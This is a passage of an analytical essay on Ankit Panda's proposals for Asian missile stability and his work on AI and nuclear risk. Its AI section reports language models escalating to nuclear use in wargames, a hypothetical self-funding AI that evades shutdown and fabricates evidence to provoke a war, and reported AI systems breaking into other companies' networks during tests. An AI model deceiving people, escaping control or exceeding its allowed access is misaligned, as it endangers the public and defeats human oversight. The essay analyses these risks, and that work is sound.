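A treaty that removed these missiles would remove much of the ambiguity, but Panda does not expect one soon. The Cold War agreements in Europe involved two blocs of roughly equal strength, and the superpowers had been negotiating since the 1960s. Asia has more rivals and almost no experience of arms control. China would also have to give up many more missiles than the United States. By late 2023, China had shown little interest in talks on nuclear stability, and the United States would not acknowledge that each country was vulnerable to the other's nuclear weapons. In 2007, Russia and the United States invited other countries to discuss a worldwide version of the INF Treaty, but few showed interest.

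As a long-term goal, Panda proposes a regional ban on nuclear-armed, ground-launched cruise missiles. China and the United States had none in 2023, so they would lose little by agreeing. But Russia had them, and North Korea was testing a missile that might become one. Verification would also be hard, because inspectors would need close enough access to tell a conventional warhead from a nuclear one, and a government could hide nuclear warheads and fit them later. Panda therefore concentrates on steps that governments can take alone or with their allies.

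### What governments could do without a treaty

The United States could address payload ambiguity most directly by keeping its ground-launched theater-range missiles non-nuclear and regularly saying so. China would then have less reason to mistake a Typhon launch for a nuclear attack. In 2023, this would have required no change to US forces or plans, because Washington had no nuclear missiles of this type and no plans for any.

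The politics have since become harder. Kroenig and Rosenstein (2025), in *Nuclear priorities for the Trump administration*, call for more deployed warheads and new theater capabilities to deter China and Russia together. The Heritage Foundation's *America's Strategic Deterrent* objects that the United States has no credible shorter-range nuclear weapons based in the region. Washington could accept much of this advice and still follow Panda's rule, because ships and aircraft can carry theater nuclear weapons too.

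Panda also wants the secretary of defense to order a review of every American missile in the region with a range between 300 and about 5,500 kilometers. Each service has developed its own missiles, often because the technology was available, and nobody had publicly assessed how China or North Korea might react to all of them together. Civilians would lead the review and publish an unclassified version. In related work, the Washington think tank CSIS has since asked several outside experts to write competing strategies for managing escalation with China for *Project Atom 2025*. They agreed that deterrence is important but disagreed about how useful nuclear weapons are for it. Only officials, however, can check such ideas against the military's actual target lists.

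The proposed consultations with allies address the separate danger that Japan, South Korea or Australia might hit a target without understanding its importance to China or North Korea. Officials would work through such cases in tabletop exercises before a war. Panda also recommends that Washington privately tell Japan and Australia not to fire American-made Tomahawks at known nuclear command sites without first consulting the United States.

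This has become more urgent as allied missiles have arrived. Japan's defense ministry announced in August 2025 that it would station the first longer-range Type 12 missiles on the southern island of Kyushu by March 2026. In May 2026, Japanese forces fired missiles from Philippine soil for the first time, and one hit an old minesweeper 47 miles away (Arthur, 2026, *Japan fires first-ever missiles from Philippine soil*). Allies learn to fire together in exercises like this, but they may not learn which targets to avoid.

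Passive defenses, such as hardened shelters, decoys and aircraft spread over more airfields, would make destroying enemy launchers less urgent. If Guam could keep operating after a DF-26 attack, American commanders would have less need to strike the brigade that launched it. The United States was already preparing bomber airfields in northern Australia, which are probably beyond the DF-26's range. The DF-27 has made those airfields less safe, so they may now need shelters too.

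Shared warning data would help governments tell an accident or a test from an attack. Panda urged Washington to use its infrared satellites to give Japan and South Korea prompt assessments of the number and type of missiles launched. The three countries' leaders had agreed to share real-time warning data on North Korean missiles in November 2022, almost a year before his report appeared, so the report did not prompt the policy. Sharing began in December 2023. The arrangement does not help China or North Korea detect missiles. China was building its own warning system with Russian help, and a false alarm there could be at least as dangerous as one in Japan.

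A regional data exchange center, where governments would share information about their missiles and peacetime launches, could reduce mistakes on all sides. Panda also suggests that the United States and China notify each other before launching any missile more than 300 kilometers. China already has a notification agreement with Russia, though only for ranges above 2,000 kilometers. Such arrangements may fail when governments most need them. North Korea tends to stop answering its hotline to the South when relations are bad, and in February 2023 Beijing did not respond when American officials tried to call about a Chinese surveillance balloon over the United States.

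### Typhon in the Philippines and Japan

Panda's last main proposal is that the United States and its allies decide in advance whether Washington would ever send missiles to an ally temporarily during a crisis, and offer assurances if it would not. China could see the shipment coming and might attack before the missiles were ready to fire.

The proposal assumed that allies would remain unwilling to host American missiles. Panda thought the Philippines an especially unlikely host, although the report acknowledged that fear of China might change some allies' minds. In April 2024 the US Army took a Typhon launcher to the northern Philippines for an exercise and left it there. Gomez (2026) reports in *US to send more missile launchers to the Philippines despite China's alarm* that the US planned to send more. In *The Philippine Missile Crisis*, Chávez (2025) warns that Filipinos could suffer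 most from the deployment.

A Typhon missile launcher also came to Japan for an exercise in September 2025, and China objected, according to Chavez (2025) in *China bristles at US Army's Typhon missile launcher in Japan*. After another exercise ended on September 24, 2026, the local defense bureau said the launcher would be stored indefinitely at Kadena Air Base on Okinawa. A local mayor called this "totally unacceptable", according to DeCamp (2026) in *Okinawa Town Strongly Protests Deployment of US Typhon Missile Launcher*. US forces in Japan declined to discuss further plans, according to a Kyodo report relayed by the Russian site Life.ru in *Военные США отказались раскрывать планы по комплексам Typhon в Японии* (2026).

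Having a launcher already on Okinawa avoids a dangerous rush to bring one in during a crisis, but it weakens Panda's reassurance in 2023 that the Army's new missiles seemed unlikely to reach deep into China at first. China's first DF-26 brigade base, at Xinyang, is about 1,500 kilometers from Kadena, within range of a Tomahawk. At the speed of the American ground-launched cruise missiles of the 1980s, a Tomahawk would take more than an hour and a half to get there, and a mobile DF-26 launcher could drive away in that time. Buildings and command posts cannot move, so they make better targets for Tomahawks, but hitting them could also damage China's control of its nuclear forces.

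### Would restraint invite an attack?

Elbridge Colby, a defense strategist, and Mike Gallagher, then a Republican congressman, defended the new American missiles in a 2019 article that Panda cites. They argued that the missiles could stop China's forces from being able to "quickly overrun America's most vulnerable allies". If Chinese leaders doubt that they can win quickly, they may never start a conventional war that could turn nuclear. On this view, more allied missiles make nuclear war less likely, and a promise to spare certain targets gives China a safe place to attack from. Colby became under secretary of defense for policy in 2025, which put him in charge of the office that Panda had wanted to lead the missile review.

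Pacific Forum's *The Pilot* argues that unless Washington greatly increases its spending on conventional weapons, it must either deploy theater nuclear weapons or improve "damage limitation", which can include destroying an enemy's nuclear weapons before they are launched. Improving damage limitation would give China more reason to fear a disarming attack.

Panda replies that reducing the risk of escalation need not weaken deterrence, which depends on the overall balance of forces and on politics. His argument is convincing for most of the proposals. Better shelters and warning data do not reduce any country's missile arsenal, and a base that can survive an attack is a less tempting target.

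The reply is weaker on which targets to strike. Panda suggests that Washington assure Beijing that it would not deliberately attack nuclear forces with conventional weapons. To be sure of keeping that promise, American commanders would have to spare every DF-26, since any of them might have a nuclear warhead. China could then fire conventional DF-26s at Guam without fear of losing the launchers. But a promise that covered only launchers the Americans knew to be nuclear would do little to reassure Beijing. A compromise would be to strike launchers seen firing at Guam and leave command posts and warhead stores alone. More missiles would then reach Guam, and how many people and aircraft survived would depend partly on the shelters built there before the war.

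## What does Panda say about AI, nuclear crises and arms control?

In Panda's scenarios for Korea and Guam, frightened people have to decide quickly what an attack means. Much of Panda's 2026 work is about how AI would affect such decisions. Panda thinks advanced AI could lead to nuclear war in new ways, but doubts the popular ideas that language models playing wargames show how a real crisis would go and that governments can control AI the way they control plutonium.

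### Language models in a simulated crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games across all three. Some scenarios put an ally's trust at stake and others the survival of a regime. Twelve of the games had a deadline.

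On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action. The signal and action did not have to match, so a model could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident, and the opponent could not tell that it was accidental.

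Tactical nuclear use occurred in 95 percent of the games, and threats of a strategic nuclear attack in 76 percent. The models differed in how far they went:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of its games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and all of its games with one.

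Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened because the accident rule replaced a lesser step with the largest one. Gemini's only all-out war came from a move it selected itself. A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that the accidents could only make a crisis worse. That is a fair criticism of the all-out war figures, but the accidents were probably too rare to explain tactical nuclear use in nearly every game.

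Panda and Reddie replied in April that such games are not really wargames. No two countries have ever fought a nuclear war, so researchers put people in imaginary crises to see how they decide under pressure, and question them afterward about their reasons. A game without people provides evidence only about language models. Payne largely agrees and calls the subject "machine psychology".

Panda and Reddie also offer an explanation for the models' aggression. Language models learn from published texts, and the classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve. Governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it, and officials express their doubts in private. Strategists have written much less about how to end a nuclear war or accept defeat in a conventional one, and Panda and Reddie suggest they should write more about both.

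The explanation is plausible but untested, and GPT-5.2's behavior complicates it. The model's training was the same in every scenario, but it was mostly restrained unless it faced losing by a deadline. This might be because little has been written about how to accept defeat, or because the scenarios also differed in other ways.

Whatever the cause, the models' behavior matters directly once armed forces ask them for advice. Payne cites Lamparth and colleagues (2024), who found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Panda and Reddie are right that Payne's games cannot predict what a president would do, but a military that plans to consult a model should want to know how it behaves in them.

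Armed forces already use language models in intelligence work, as Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had produced the report with a language model, and the military prepared to intercept the ship by force. Officials discovered that the report was false shortly before the operation, according to *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (Mehta, 2026). Payne's games would not have revealed this weakness, because the model got a fact wrong rather than recommending an action. Bad advice might be harder to catch, since nobody can check a recommendation against a satellite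 photograph.

Governments have been more willing to limit AI's role in the launch decision itself. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that AI must never replace human judgment in that decision (Shanahan, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, 2025). Automated launches, the subject of Schwartz and Horowitz's *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), would be credible because people would have less control over them, but this would also make a false alarm harder to stop. Panda has mentioned one version of this danger, a badly built North Korean system that retaliates automatically. The agreement between Xi and Biden does not cover intelligence, so it would not have prevented the false report about the ship.

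### Could an AI system provoke a war between two countries?

A catalytic nuclear war is one that a third party deliberately starts between two nuclear-armed states, usually because it expects to gain. Writers on the subject have mostly imagined the third party as a smaller nuclear power, an ally that wants its protector to step in, or a terrorist group. In *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, Panda (2026) suggests that the third party could be an AI system.

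Panda considers "self-sovereign AI", a system that pays for its own computing power and can keep running and expanding without human involvement. It might earn money from small online jobs or steal it from poorly protected banks. It would be hard to shut down because it would not depend on one company's data center. It could also cause a nuclear crisis without accessing any nuclear system.

In one of Panda's scenarios, an anonymous online analyst who tracks a country's missiles is actually an AI system. Journalists cite the analyst, and a rival's intelligence service follows the account because it has never been wrong. During a crisis, the system publishes convincing but false evidence that the country has moved nuclear warheads to a forward base. The rival's officials conclude that they would have less warning of an attack, so they raise the readiness of their own forces. The first country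 sees only the rival's preparations.

Many things would have to go wrong together for this to happen. The system would have to support itself long enough to build a reputation, without anyone finding out what it was. It would also need a goal that a crisis would advance, such as stopping two governments from regulating the computers it ran on, or one it pursued regardless of the danger. And the rival's analysts would have to believe the account without checking it properly. Panda acknowledges that the analysts might have equally capable AI to help them.

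The evidence so far supports only part of this. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that their systems had unexpectedly broken into other companies' networks during internal tests. These incidents show that an AI system can do harm while pursuing a task people gave it, but not that one can support itself financially for months.

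Another possibility on Panda's list requires fewer assumptions. A government that finds an AI system in its networks during a crisis may be unable to tell who controls it, and may assume that the enemy does. The system would not need a reputation or any interest in the crisis, so one that had escaped from a company's test could cause the same confusion.

Paul Slovic and Herbert Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, think AI systems already in use could, in a crisis, reinforce leaders' blind spots, speed up escalation and give leaders more information than they can absorb. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) similarly argues that the fear of AI launching nuclear weapons has drawn attention away from more realistic threats.

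The false report about the Chinese ship fits Slovic and Lin's account much better than Panda's. Slovic and Lin are probably right about which danger is greater today, since Panda says only that self-sovereign AI is probably getting closer. But in both accounts, an official believes something false and has little time to check it. A rule against moving forces based on a single unconfirmed source would have helped in the ship case and would also help against Panda's fake analyst.

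### Why computing power is not like plutonium

People who want to control AI often draw lessons from nuclear weapons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that do this. In his background paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Panda finds some useful lessons in the comparison but warns that "fissile material is not compute". Fissile material is the uranium or plutonium that fuels a nuclear bomb, and compute is computing power.

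Governments could not keep the physics of the bomb secret for long, so they concentrated on controlling its ingredients. This was easier because only two materials are suitable in practice, uranium-235 and plutonium-239. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs, can therefore define a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a country could make one bomb, as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors account for a country's nuclear material and check whether an amount that large is missing.

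Nobody can draw such a line for AI with the same confidence, because the danger from a system also depends on its data, design, training and alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches what people intend. Lawmakers can still choose a number, as in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. But better methods can produce the same abilities with fewer calculations, while a bomb will always need kilograms of uranium or plutonium. Private companies also make and distribute most computing power, whereas states have always monopolized the material in weapons programs.

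AI may also never have a moment like the bombing of Hiroshima, which made the whole world aware of a new weapon. Even nuclear breakthroughs were sometimes hard to recognize. American aircraft detected traces of the first Soviet test in 1949, but analysts disagreed about what they meant, and President Truman apparently remained doubtful long afterward. Panda expects that news of a comparable advance in AI might spread slowly too.

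Panda thinks other lessons carry over better. The United States vets the people who work with its nuclear weapons, and Panda would apply the same principle to military AI, partly because of reports that some people's behavior has changed after using AI systems. Misperception and poor communication caused much of the danger in the Cuban Missile Crisis, so even a well-designed AI system could cause a disaster in a careless or hurried organization. Under the Nonproliferation Treaty, countries that gave up the bomb gained access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to work toward disarmament. An AI treaty would need similar incentives, which Panda thinks would be hard to find.

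Panda and Christopher LaRoche, another Carnegie researcher, returned to the comparison in a Foreign Affairs essay, "The Trouble With the Nuclear-AI Analogy". In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argued that governments should work on controlling AI at home before seeking international frameworks. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, also thinks nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray.

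An international agency still has prominent supporters. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI equivalent of the IAEA, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis have pointed to the same model, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, which argues against it. The case for an agency is that AI's effects cross borders, so no country can protect itself by regulating only its own companies. Trusted inspectors could also reassure a government that restrains its companies but fears its rivals will race ahead.

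Supporters can also point out that the IAEA opened in 1957, eleven years before countries began signing the Nonproliferation Treaty, and gained many of its powers later. An AI agency could likewise start with incident reports and shared testing methods, before anyone had agreed on how much computing power is dangerous. This is a good answer to Panda's point about thresholds, and it is close to what the experts at the Federation of American Scientists' February meeting favored. They doubted that anyone could copy the whole nuclear system but thought small agreements and voluntary commitments could be a start. However, such an agency could not prove that a rival was keeping its word.

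### How would rivals check on each other?

*Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay by Panda and James McKeon (2026), is about that kind of proof. They wrote it when leading figures in AI were calling for companies to "pace" their most advanced work, which raises the question of how anyone would know whether competitors were doing so. Panda and McKeon think people in AI often confuse two kinds of verification.

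IAEA inspectors work inside a country to check that its civilian nuclear program really is civilian. The AI equivalent would be inspecting how a country's companies use their computing power. In arms control, rival states agree on limits and then check each other. The checks can be very intrusive, as under the INF Treaty, or entirely remote, as with the worldwide network of sensors that detects nuclear tests.

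A government can order its own companies to admit inspectors and punish those that refuse, but the United States and China would each have to accept foreign scrutiny voluntarily. Panda and McKeon conclude from nuclear history that domestic and international politics have been the main obstacle to good verification, although technology has limited it too.

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union differed mainly over how many inspections a complete ban on nuclear tests should allow each year, as Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative*. The United States wanted seven and the Soviet Union offered three. That summer they settled for a treaty that permitted underground tests and required no inspections. The dispute was political, but it had a technical cause. Distant instruments could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, and better ones would have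 narrowed the disagreement.

That is a good reason to follow Panda and McKeon's advice and start technical work before an agreement looks likely. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their methods. Two years later the two countries ratified a treaty they had signed in 1974 to limit the size of underground tests. The experiments were not the only cause, since relations had also improved greatly, but they gave both countries tested methods to use when the politics changed.

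Panda and McKeon also want negotiators to bring in technical advisers and settle definitions carefully, however tedious that is. They propose an exchange among verification experts and say that nuclear weapons and AI experts need to talk to each other more. They see the purpose of verification as keeping governments from planning around their worst fears. In AI, those fears include a superintelligent system that nobody controls and a rival building superintelligence first.

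Nuclear history may still make an AI agreement look easier to verify than it is. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could count missiles and watch factory gates. AI is harder to monitor because the same computer chips can serve a company's customers and train a forbidden model on the same day, and a thief can copy the finished model. Even if Washington and Beijing both wanted an agreement, they would have to define the forbidden training and find a way to detect it without exposing commercial and military secrets. Until a working method exists, a government that merely dislikes inspections can claim they are impossible without being proved wrong.
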